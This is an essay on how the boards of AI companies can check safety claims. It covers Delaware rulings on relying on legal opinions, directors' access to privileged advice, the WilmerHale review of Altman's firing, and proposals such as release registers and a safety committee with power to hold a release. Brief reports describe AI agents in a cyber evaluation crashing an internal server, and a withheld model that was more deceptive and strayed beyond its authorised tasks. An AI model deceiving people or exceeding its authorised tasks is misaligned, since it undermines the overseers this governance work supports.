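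### The Boardwalk rulings

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled for the investors in November 2021, after a trial. He found that Baker Botts had not written the opinion in good faith and called it "a contrived effort to generate the client's desired result". The firm had considered real-world effects only when they helped Loews. A Baker Botts partner's notes read "no effect–screw min", which could plausibly mean "screw minority". Laster also held that the wrong body within the general partner had accepted the opinion, and that the lawyers' bad faith counted as the general partner's own. He awarded about $690 million plus interest.

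The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the trial judge in December 2022 without deciding whether the law firm Skadden had given its opinion honestly. Under the partnership agreement, a general partner that relied on an adviser's opinion was "conclusively presumed" to have acted in good faith if it reasonably believed the subject was within the adviser's expertise. The court found that the right body had made the decision and had reasonably relied on Skadden's opinion, so the general partner owed no damages.

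The case then returned to Laster in the Delaware Court of Chancery with several claims undecided. In his September 2024 opinion, he noted that the reversal had not altered any of his factual findings. He found the Supreme Court's ruling hard to interpret, but concluded that it meant nobody had breached the agreement, and dismissed the remaining claims.

On 10 December 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to two, that he had misread it. The majority held that the Baker Botts opinion itself had to be honest, and that Skadden's view that it was acceptable could not make up for dishonesty. It accepted Laster's findings of bad faith, so the general partner had breached the agreement, though it still owed no damages. The court sent a claim that Loews had wrongfully caused the breach back to the lower court. The two dissenting justices conceded that the record was "far from perfect" for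 Loews but thought that Laster had replaced the lawyers' reading of the agreement with his own. They would have found that the opinion met the good-faith standard.

In a brief order on 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a further claim, that Loews had unjustly enriched itself through the buyout (*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, 2026). Loews (2026) confirmed in February that these claims against it and some of its subsidiaries were still pending, and the Court of Chancery does not appear to have decided them yet. Loews (2025) has defended its 2018 process as appropriate, and its *2025 Annual Report* describes the litigation as "deeply frustrating and potentially highly consequential".

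The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026) predicts that the December ruling will settle the standard for judging such opinions. A lawyer can be wrong in good faith, so an opinion does not fail merely because a court disagrees with it. Baker Botts's opinion failed because the courts found that the firm had not honestly applied its expertise to the facts.

Boardwalk's general partner avoided damages because of its partnership agreement. Section 141(e) contains no conclusive presumption, and shareholders can rebut a director's reliance in any of the ways listed in *Brehm*. Directors of an AI company who knew that an opinion had assumed away the main facts would therefore be less protected than that general partner. The Boardwalk claims also show that whoever pushes for a convenient opinion can still face claims after the people who relied on it have avoided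 damages.

### One release and four kinds of legal advice

Suppose an AI company's safety framework requires full testing of any update that significantly increases what a model can do. The company has retrained a model, and quick tests suggest it has become much better at finding flaws in software. Full tests would take three weeks. The CEO, who has seen the quick results, tells the directors that "legal has cleared" an immediate release. The directors have not seen the results and have no other reason to be suspicious, so they let the release go ahead. Criminals then use the model in a costly cyberattack.

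The table shows how each doctrine would probably apply, depending on what the lawyers had been asked and told.

| What the lawyers did | Directors, under section 141(e) | CEO, under the advice-of-counsel defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody asked them | Probably protected, since they relied on an officer's statement | Not protected |
| Approved the release without knowing about the quick results | Probably protected | Not protected |
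| Said orally that no statute required the tests | Probably protected if they heard only the CEO's version | Protected at most against a charge of knowingly breaking a statute |
| Wrote, with all the facts, that the framework did not require the tests | Protected on what the framework required | Strong evidence of good faith on the same point |

If nobody asked the lawyers about the model, the CEO has no advice to rely on, even if the CEO honestly confused it with another model that the lawyers had cleared. The directors have more protection because section 141(e) covers their reliance on an officer's statement, as long as they have no grounds to doubt it.

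In the next version, the CEO tells the lawyer that the update is minor, and the lawyer correctly replies that the framework exempts minor updates. That advice does not apply to the real update, and the defence fails because the CEO did not disclose all the facts. If the CEO had not seen the quick results either, that would be evidence of honesty, but the lawyer would still not have approved the release on the real facts. A director who had seen the results could not rely in good faith on advice that ignored them.

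Spoken advice can count as legal advice, as Scully's appeal shows, but people may remember it differently, as Murati found when she checked Altman's account with Kwon. In this version, the general counsel said only that no statute required the tests, and the CEO told the board that legal had cleared the release. The lawyer may have been wrong about the statute, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If so, a CEO who honestly relied on the advice has a defence to a charge of knowingly breaking the law, but that would not excuse exaggerating the advice to the board. Directors who heard the lawyer's actual words would know that nobody had yet said whether the framework required the tests.

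A full written opinion would quote the relevant clause, identify the version of the framework, describe the quick results and explain why the increase was not "significant". If a court later disagreed with the opinion, the directors and the CEO could still show they had relied on it in good faith, although the company might have to pay a penalty for breaking its framework. Their position would be much weaker if they knew the lawyer had written the opinion to fit the launch date, as Laster found Baker Botts had written its opinion to fit its client's wishes.

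The written opinion also carries a risk for directors that the vaguer versions do not, because they learn from it that the model has become much better at finding software flaws. The opinion protects them on whether the framework required more tests, but they now know of a possible danger and must respond to it in good faith. Directors might therefore prefer to hear only that legal has cleared the model, although deliberately avoiding the details would be hard to reconcile with good faith. Shareholders could also prove the avoidance more easily if the directors had been offered the opinion and declined to read it.

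### Law, company policy and safety

A lawyer may be right that no law requires a particular safety review. In 1980, a lawyer similarly told Trans Union's directors that the law did not require a banker's opinion on whether the sale price was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed with the lawyer but still found that the directors had not informed themselves properly before selling the company.

Company policy can require a review when the law does not, as with the Deployment Safety Board in 2023. Lawyers are good at reading such policies, but a policy may have someone else decide whether it requires a review of a given model, as OpenAI's does in unclear cases.

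Under SB 53, whether the law requires a review can depend on the developer's published framework, so a lawyer advising a large developer in California has to read that framework before saying that no review is legally required. Whether internal rules outside the framework require a review is still a separate question.

Whether the model is safe is a technical question for the people who test it and its safeguards. A lawyer can explain what a framework means by "significantly", but not how much better a model has become at attacking computer systems. Under *Brehm*, directors who rely on a lawyer to assess that improvement risk losing their protection, because they could not reasonably believe the assessment was within the lawyer's competence.

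A model that seems safe may still need a review under the company's policy, as Rosie Campbell's testimony about the India test suggested. A review is partly meant to check whether people are right to think a model is harmless, and it can't catch their mistakes if they can skip it whenever they think so.

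## Confidential legal advice and the board's right to see it

A director who hears that "legal has cleared" a model may ask to read the advice, and the CEO may answer that it is privileged. Privilege lets a client keep legal advice confidential, even from a court. Companies have good reasons to want it, because executives may stop consulting lawyers if they expect a prosecutor or a competitor to read their questions. But privilege can also protect a false claim of clearance, because colleagues who assume they may not see the advice don't compare it with what the executive reported. In Delaware, an executive can rarely use privilege to keep the advice from a director.

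### What privilege covers

Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, gave the usual definition of privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The client here is the company. Employees who need the advice for their work can usually read it without the company losing its privilege, so a safety lead who has to decide whether to test a model can ask for the advice on that question. Management may refuse the request, but privilege does not require it to refuse.

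Facts are not privileged. In the case before Stein, authors suing OpenAI over its training data wanted to know why the company had deleted two datasets made from pirated books. Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer, testified about who was involved in the decision and when they made it, but would not discuss the reasons. Stein let OpenAI keep its legal advice confidential, but thought its outside lawyers had been wrong to stop Trinh from answering a question about non-privileged facts.

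When an executive says that lawyers cleared a model, colleagues can ask which lawyer handled it and when. An executive who invented the clearance will struggle to answer, and if no lawyer gave advice, there is no advice for privilege to protect.

### Directors as joint clients

Directors are generally entitled to see their company's confidential legal advice, while employees can only ask for it. In the leading case, *Kalisman v. Friedman* (April 2013), Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, opposed a plan to restructure the company's finances and sued the other directors. *Court Orders Company to Provide Privileged Communications to Dissident Director* (O'Bryan, 2013) describes how the Court of Chancery ordered lawyers for the company and for a board committee to give him their communications with the other directors. The lawyers also had to hand over messages sent inside their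 own firms.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that all directors are responsible for managing the company, so each is a joint client when a lawyer advises the company. The company cannot choose which directors get which information. The Delaware Court of Chancery noted in a later case that since 1987 Delaware has treated directors as joint clients for legal advice given while they are on the board.

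The WeWork case is closer than Kalisman's to the problem of a CEO who withholds legal advice, because the refusal came from managers rather than other directors. WeWork, which rents out office space, was short of money in 2019, and its investor SoftBank proposed a rescue that included buying up to $3 billion of shares. The board appointed two directors, Bruce Dunlevie and Lewis Frankfort, as a special committee to evaluate the proposal. When SoftBank cancelled the share purchase in April 2020, the committee sued SoftBank in WeWork's name.

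WeWork's managers, led by a CEO whom SoftBank had chosen, then recommended adding new directors to decide whether the committee had the authority to sue. The board appointed two, as a new committee, for a two-month term at $250,000 each, and they decided that the first committee lacked that authority. Dunlevie and Frankfort suspected the outcome had been settled in advance. They asked to see the managers' discussions with WeWork's lawyers about forming the new committee, and the managers claimed privilege.

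In *In re WeWork Litigation* (2020), Chancellor Bouchard noted that no Delaware court had yet decided whether managers could withhold a company's privileged information from its directors. He ruled that they could not do so on their own, because directors are presumptively entitled to that information and managers work under the board. The managers had argued that they would be less open with lawyers if two hostile groups of directors could read the results. That worry is reasonable, but Bouchard held that the board's authority took precedence. He also ordered WeWork's CEO, its chief legal officer and an outside lawyer to give depositions.

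A CEO who won't show a director the legal department's advice on a safety review is claiming the same power WeWork's managers claimed. The director can ask the general counsel for the advice directly, and the general counsel has no duty to withhold it, because the director is a joint client.

However, an AI company could release a model before a director manages to enforce this right. The WeWork committee first asked for information in May 2020 and got its order on 21 August, even though Bouchard ruled three days after the hearing. The right is also limited to directors of the company that received the advice, so someone who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the operating company's could not rely on *Kalisman* alone to see the operating company's legal advice.

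### When a company can withhold advice from a director

Laster recognised three limits on a director's access. A director can agree to less access in advance. A board can openly appoint a special committee, which can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice from directors who are not on it. And a board or committee can withhold advice from a director whose conflict with the company is so serious that they can no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyers to represent them too.

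According to Reed Smith (2013), Laster let Kalisman see the legal advice given to a committee he had belonged to, but not the advice given to a subcommittee he had not been on. So if an AI company's board assigned safety oversight to a committee with its own lawyers, other directors might not be able to read all of the legal advice that committee received.

The exception for open conflict is hard to meet. WeWork's managers said that Dunlevie and Frankfort had become the company's opponents when they hired separate lawyers and warned of "considerable liability". Bouchard thought this was far from clear, since the dispute seemed to be with SoftBank. He also noted that the board had never decided to withhold anything. A director who presses hard about a skipped safety review is probably still a joint client.

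These rules also protect a CEO who is a director, as Altman was when the other directors secretly discussed removing him in 2023. If they took advice from the board's lawyers without openly forming a committee, Altman might have been entitled to see it, because he had no reason yet to think those lawyers no longer represented him. Directors investigating a CEO therefore need to form the committee openly and hire its lawyer properly, even though this warns the CEO.

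### Inspecting the company's records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law gives directors a second right, to inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their position. Manwaring (2016), in *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*, calls this access "virtually unfettered". If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. That would be hard to prove if the director wants to know whether a model went through a required review.

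Shareholders have much narrower access. The 2025 amendments to section 220 define the "books and records" they can normally inspect as a list of core documents (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2025). Under the text published by Counsel Stack, that list would include a legal opinion that directors received before voting on a launch, though the company could still withhold it as privileged. A court can order the company to produce other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

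According to the official summary of the bill, which Delaware Litigation quotes, the new definition of "books and records" sets out what a stockholder may demand. A company might still argue that the definition limits directors too, because it applies to the whole of section 220. But directors' access to legal advice also rests on their responsibility for the company, which the amendments did not change.

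Shareholders who show good cause can sometimes see a company's privileged legal advice under an exception named after *Garner v. Wolfinbarger*, a 1970 federal appeals case. Judges consider how serious and plausible the claim is, whether the conduct was illegal, whether the shareholders could get the information elsewhere, and whether they have identified particular documents or are just searching for something useful. Advice about the lawsuit is harder to get than advice given before the disputed act.

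The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the exception in 2014, when a pension fund was investigating how Wal-Mart had handled reports of bribery at its Mexican subsidiary. The court upheld an order to produce privileged documents but said the test was very difficult to satisfy. The exception could suit a case where an executive is suspected of falsely claiming that lawyers approved skipping a safety review, since the advice itself would show whether the executive had misreported it. The argument for disclosure would be stronger if skipping the review broke a law like SB 53 than if it broke only company policy.

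The Wal-Mart fund also obtained officers' files. The 2025 list would now make such files much harder to get before a lawsuit. Shareholders can still use *Garner* when the two sides in a lawsuit exchange evidence, but they must first survive a motion to dismiss, usually without having seen the advice.

### Relying on legal advice in court

A company or executive who keeps legal advice secret usually cannot also use it as a defence. Paul Bilzerian, a corporate raider, faced criminal charges over secret purchases of shares in takeover targets. He wanted to testify that he had believed his actions were legal, without revealing what his lawyers had told him. The Los Angeles Times' *Prosecution Could Bring Bilzerian Lawyers to Stand* reported Judge Robert Ward's ruling that, if he did, prosecutors could ask him how he had learned what the law was, which might include his lawyers' advice.

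An appeals court upheld the ruling in *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), writing that privilege cannot be both "a shield and a sword". The law firm Morvillo Abramowitz explains that it would be unfair to let someone rely on legal advice while preventing the other side from testing the facts behind it. In October 2025 a federal judge applied the same rule in a shareholder suit against Elon Musk, whose side planned to argue that the defendants, after consulting lawyers, had believed in good faith that their conduct was lawful.

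The dispute over OpenAI's deleted datasets shows how a company can avoid this. OpenAI first told the authors it had deleted the data because it was no longer using them. Later it claimed all its reasons were privileged and tried to withdraw the earlier statements. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had given up its privilege. At a hearing in January, Judge Stein called the changes of position "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). Three weeks later, he reversed the magistrate judge's ruling.

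Stein held that saying the datasets were unused revealed no legal advice. He also held that denying wilful infringement, which the authors would have to prove, would not put the advice at issue, but claiming to have believed that the conduct was legal would. OpenAI promised not to make that claim, so it kept its privilege. A company sued over a skipped safety review could make the same choice and argue only that the review was not required. But an executive who testified that "legal told me we could ship" would have to answer questions about what the lawyers said.

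The executive may not be free to disclose the legal advice, because the privilege belongs to the company. *A Primer on the Collisions Between Corporate Attorney-Client Privilege and Executives* (Shepard, Lang and Kotlarsky, 2022) found only a few reported cases in which an executive wanted to use the company's legal advice as a defence to criminal charges and the company wanted to keep it secret. Those cases suggest that judges should balance the two interests. An executive who did receive legal advice might therefore have trouble proving it.

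The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that when control of a company changes, so does control of its attorney-client privilege. A new board can therefore decide whether to disclose earlier legal advice, regardless of what the old CEO or board would have done.

### Whom the company's lawyers work for

A general counsel's client is the company, even if the CEO hired them and they report to the CEO. Model Rule 1.13, which the American Bar Association wrote and states have adopted in varying forms, starts from this principle. It requires a lawyer to act if they know that someone in the company is violating a legal duty to it, or breaking a law in a way that could make the company responsible, and the violation is likely to cause the company substantial injury. The lawyer must normally take the matter to a higher authority in the company, up to the board if necessary. A lawyer who is fired for doing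 so must make sure that the board finds out why.

If the board fails to stop a clear violation of law, the model rule lets the lawyer reveal confidential information outside the company to prevent substantial injury to the company. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires lawyers to report upward within the company but does not permit this disclosure. A lawyer there who has told the board and been ignored may have to resign without publicly explaining why.

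A general counsel who learns that the CEO has knowingly misreported legal advice to the directors, and who expects serious harm, would therefore usually have to tell the board. The false statement that Murati described is a less clear case, because Altman allegedly made it to a colleague rather than the directors, and skipping the DSB would have broken no known law. Under SB 53, skipping a review that the company's framework requires is illegal. The fine would hardly harm a company of OpenAI's size, but a serious accident and the resulting lawsuits could.

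The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has stricter rules, known as Part 205, for lawyers who represent companies before it, including those who advise on what goes into SEC filings. A lawyer who sees credible evidence of a material securities violation or breach of fiduciary duty must report it to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the CEO. The chief legal officer must then look into it. If the company does not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. Lawyers can skip the executives if reporting to them would be futile.

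Part 205 applies once a company has filed a registration statement for a public offering, even if the SEC has not yet allowed the offering to proceed. A confidential draft probably does not count as a filing. Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans* reported that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a proposed offering, a week after Anthropic announced that it had done the same. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026, according to a Fortune article that month on its share structure, so Part 205 now applies to its securities lawyers. OpenAI does not appear to have filed publicly yet.

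Part 205 would cover a lawyer who helps describe the company's safety reviews to investors, but it may not cover one who only interprets the safety framework. The description could be misleading if an executive had falsely declared a review unnecessary.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned as CEO, OpenAI's new directors hired lawyers to find out why the old board had fired him. Two of them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, interviewed several law firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). They chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The firm reported to a special committee that Taylor and Summers led.

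OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors and OpenAI executives, and had reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the directors fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. WilmerHale concluded that they had the authority to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board declared its full confidence in Altman and reinstated him as a director.

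OpenAI did not disclose whether WilmerHale thought Altman had told the truth. The firm examined issues brought to the old board, which should have included Sutskever's memo and its section on Kwon's opinion about the DSB. But the published summary doesn't include a finding on the accusation in that section, and OpenAI has not said whether the investigators asked Kwon about it. WilmerHale did find that the old board's announcement that Altman had not been consistently candid accurately described the directors' reasons, but this doesn't establish whether they were right about him.

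It is also unclear how much WilmerHale put in writing. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted a report and that OpenAI did not publish it. OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings and findings but no written report. Companies often keep such investigations secret, as JD Journal noted while this one was under way. Anything they publish can help people who sue them. But companies can choose to disclose their findings, as General Motors did when it gave Valukas's report on its ignition switch to Congress and to the safety regulator, which published it with some parts removed.

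Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist in May 2024, in a reply quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. They rejected the account Toner and McCauley had given in the magazine, and pointed out that their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review. They also stressed its finding that safety concerns had not required replacing Altman. Toner and McCauley had objected that OpenAI gave few specifics to justify its conclusion and did not release the report even to employees.

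The finding about safety conflicts less with Toner's account than it seems to. Toner said Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes. Directors could fire a CEO for that because they no longer trusted him, even if they did not believe any particular product was dangerous. WilmerHale could accurately attribute such a firing to a loss of trust, and readers of the summary would not learn that safety reviews were part of the reason.

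Sutskever testified that the investigators interviewed him. He said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. This could make critics suspicious, but it does not show that the two influenced the findings. As directors, they were entitled to examine WilmerHale's findings, while everyone else had to rely on their summary.

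Musk's lawsuit revealed some of what the review had not. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Altman's firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Before the trial, Musk asked the court to exclude the WilmerHale findings, arguing in part that OpenAI was selectively disclosing privileged material.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed to exclude the review from evidence. OpenAI's witnesses could testify that the company had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent law firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on its work. Testing that claim would have required a trial of the investigation itself.

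## What a board must be able to check for itself

Directors are entitled to read their company's legal advice, but they will think to ask for it only if they know someone has claimed a clearance. A board therefore needs verification rights, meaning the power to check safety claims at their source without management's permission.

Directors of listed companies already have such powers over the accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires nearly every company on an American stock exchange to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports to it and not to the CEO. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and it must let employees complain anonymously about the accounting. The Act does not extend these powers to AI safety, so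 a company could comply with it without having a similar committee to check its models.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed using internal auditors to fill part of that gap. These are employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board independently of senior managers. Schuett argued that they could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that they add friction, that they can come to serve management's interests, and that their value depends on their ability to recognise bad practices.

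### A register of every release

The board needs a list of every model the company has released, given to a partner or used extensively in-house, with the review each one passed or the exemption that excused it. The models on the list should come from engineering records, such as those of the systems that serve models to users. An executive who exempts a model in conversation will not add it to a log of exemptions, but the release will still appear in the engineering records, so the board can see that the model has no review or exemption listed.

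Auditors look for unrecorded sales in the same way. They start from the shipping records and check that each shipment has an invoice, because the invoices alone won't show which ones are missing. A similar list at NASA would have shown senior managers the six waivers before Challenger's last flight.

The register should also record decisions to continue after a warning. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, reconstructed the weeks before the Hugging Face breach from the company's own disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier failures.

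Software can fill in most of a register automatically, so keeping one should take little effort. Deciding when an altered model counts as a new one is harder. If a partner uses its own copy of a model, as Microsoft reportedly did in India, the register will also be incomplete unless the contract requires the partner to report each use.

### Review unless someone signs an exemption

If the rules require review only for certain models, someone has to show that a given model is one of them. A safer rule requires review of every release unless someone signs a written exemption. American securities law similarly requires a company to register a sale of shares unless an exemption applies, and the US Supreme Court held in 1953 that the company claiming the exemption has to prove that it applies. Companies that use the common exemptions for private sales also file a short notice with the Securities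 and Exchange Commission.

A signed exemption should state the clause it relies on, the facts and any quick test results. It should expire when any of these changes, so that somebody has to sign again. A rule like this would have forced Boeing to reconsider its description of MCAS after making the software more powerful.

The signature matters because people are more careful about what they sign than about what they say in a meeting. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the CEO and CFO to certify the company's financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Signing a false safety exemption would not by itself carry that penalty, but the signer could not later claim to have been misunderstood. The signer should not be the person responsible for launching the model on time.

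A company that ships updates every day cannot write half a page about each one. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), or its equivalent, could approve one exemption for a class of updates, such as changes to the app around a model. Staff could release an urgent security fix first and sign for it within a day. Because classes tend to grow, the board should see how many releases went out under each.

### Legal clearance from the lawyer who gave it

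When an exemption rests on legal advice, the lawyer should address that advice to the directors and send it to them. In large loans, the borrower's law firm often addresses a signed opinion to the lender, because the lender has little reason to trust the borrower's account of the advice. The lawyer should state the question answered, the facts assumed, and whether the answer concerns the law, the company's own policy or both.

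This would prevent the problem Murati described, in which the CEO and the general counsel gave different accounts of the same advice. Directors could insist on it without accusing anyone, because it would work equally well whether the CEO had misunderstood the advice or invented it.

Formal opinions are slow and expensive, and lawyers tend to hedge them. For a routine release, a two-sentence email from the lawyer would be enough. A lawyer can also write what the CEO wants to hear. The Delaware courts found that Baker Botts had done this for Loews. For an important release, the directors may therefore want a second lawyer to read the opinion.

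### Test results and the people who ran them

A summary can be accurate and still leave out what a director most needs to know. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave the evaluator METR a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

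METR saw the private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A director who had read only the public sentence would have known that the figure was under two, but might not have guessed how close to two it was.

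Directors should therefore be able to open the test files and question the testers without a manager in the room. Anthropic's October 2024 policy partly met this need by requiring the company to send the board its capability report along with the decision to proceed. The main drawback is the time such checks take, since one evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts and testers can't run new tests while they are explaining old results to directors.

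### Lawyers and engineers who work for the board

Part-time directors cannot read thousands of transcripts, so they need staff of their own. The SSC is made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation's board and the company's, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

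The foundation could probably demand more from OpenAI. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the company must provide the staff, models and research that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Few audit committees have such a favourable clause. But borrowed employees would later return to the company, so the Safety and Security Committee also needs a few engineers whose careers do not depend on management. A few million dollars a year would probably pay for them and an outside lawyer.

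The SSC's own lawyer would be useful even when nobody suspects anything. In 2023, a call to Jason Kwon about the legal clearance might have revealed that the directors were considering firing Altman. If a board's lawyer questions the general counsel about exemptions every month, one more question doesn't reveal what the directors are considering.

### The power to hold a release

OpenAI's SSC has an unusually strong version of this power on paper. The committee already had it when OpenAI agreed to preserve it in October 2025. At the time, OpenAI was reorganising its business as a public benefit corporation and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Under the California memorandum, the SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract giving the SSC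 an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments, including a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety.

The SSC has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions before a final review had held up other models. He said management had not pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee.

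An exemption could still get past the SSC. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and must receive the information that its directors receive. If management tells neither board that a model skipped its review, he won't learn of it from them. The approval contract might prevent this by requiring the company to bring every release to the committee, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

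Critics have focused on who the directors are. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, all of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board except Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The agreements required a second director who was not on the company's board by late October, and Christiano's appointment met that deadline. The two directors added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant OpenAI customers. CalMatters asked the company how it would protect the foundation's independence and got no answer (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

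The overlap's one advantage is that most of the foundation's directors hear whatever the company's board hears. The rule about considering only the mission also binds them on both boards. But they would be checking a launch they may have approved as part of the company's business plan. The California memorandum requires annual training on their separate duties, given by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. It would be safer to let any one director demand a document or an interview, so that Kolter or Christiano would not need the votes of the other nine.

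Management can also stop a release itself. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. So OpenAI can hold back a finished model because of its reviews, even at commercial cost. It isn't clear what part the SSC played, so the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's managers than about its directors.

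### Employees who can reach the directors

In 2022 an OpenAI director learned of Microsoft's test in India from an employee in a hallway. Staff who run or write up safety tests need a way to reach a director the same day, because the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires could arrive after a launch.

They also need to believe that they will not lose their jobs for using it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. A week later they wrote to the SSC and other oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three denied leaking a story to The Information about models that would be harder to monitor. Balesni said he had coordinated his outside work with board members and senior executives. Wang said she still had access to an executive's email from earlier recruiting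 work because IT had not removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found they broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

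Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and neither could the SSC with only the letter and management's reply. It would need the investigation file and separate interviews with the three researchers and their managers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thinks the law does not protect disclosures to private safety groups and probably should not, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. If he is right, employees need a safe way to reach the directors even more.

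Around the same time, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that October. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. A director should interview Robinson because he would know what went into the reports and what people had argued about leaving out, though his remark does not show that any report was wrong.

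Corporate governance has precedents for both dismissals and resignations. Professional standards for internal auditors call for the board to approve the removal of the chief auditor. When an outside auditor resigns from a listed company, the company has four business days to disclose the resignation and any recent disagreements, and the auditor writes a letter confirming or disputing that account. An AI company could notify its safety committee before dismissing anyone who reviews models, and let the committee interview anyone who leaves. The committee should not have a veto over dismissals, because some of those employees will have broken a confidentiality rule that the company has good reason to enforce.

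### Outside evaluators who report to the board

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

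METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's own directors should get the full version, because the need to keep evidence from competitors is no reason to withhold it from the board.

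Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. The pilots it announced in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce offered less than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

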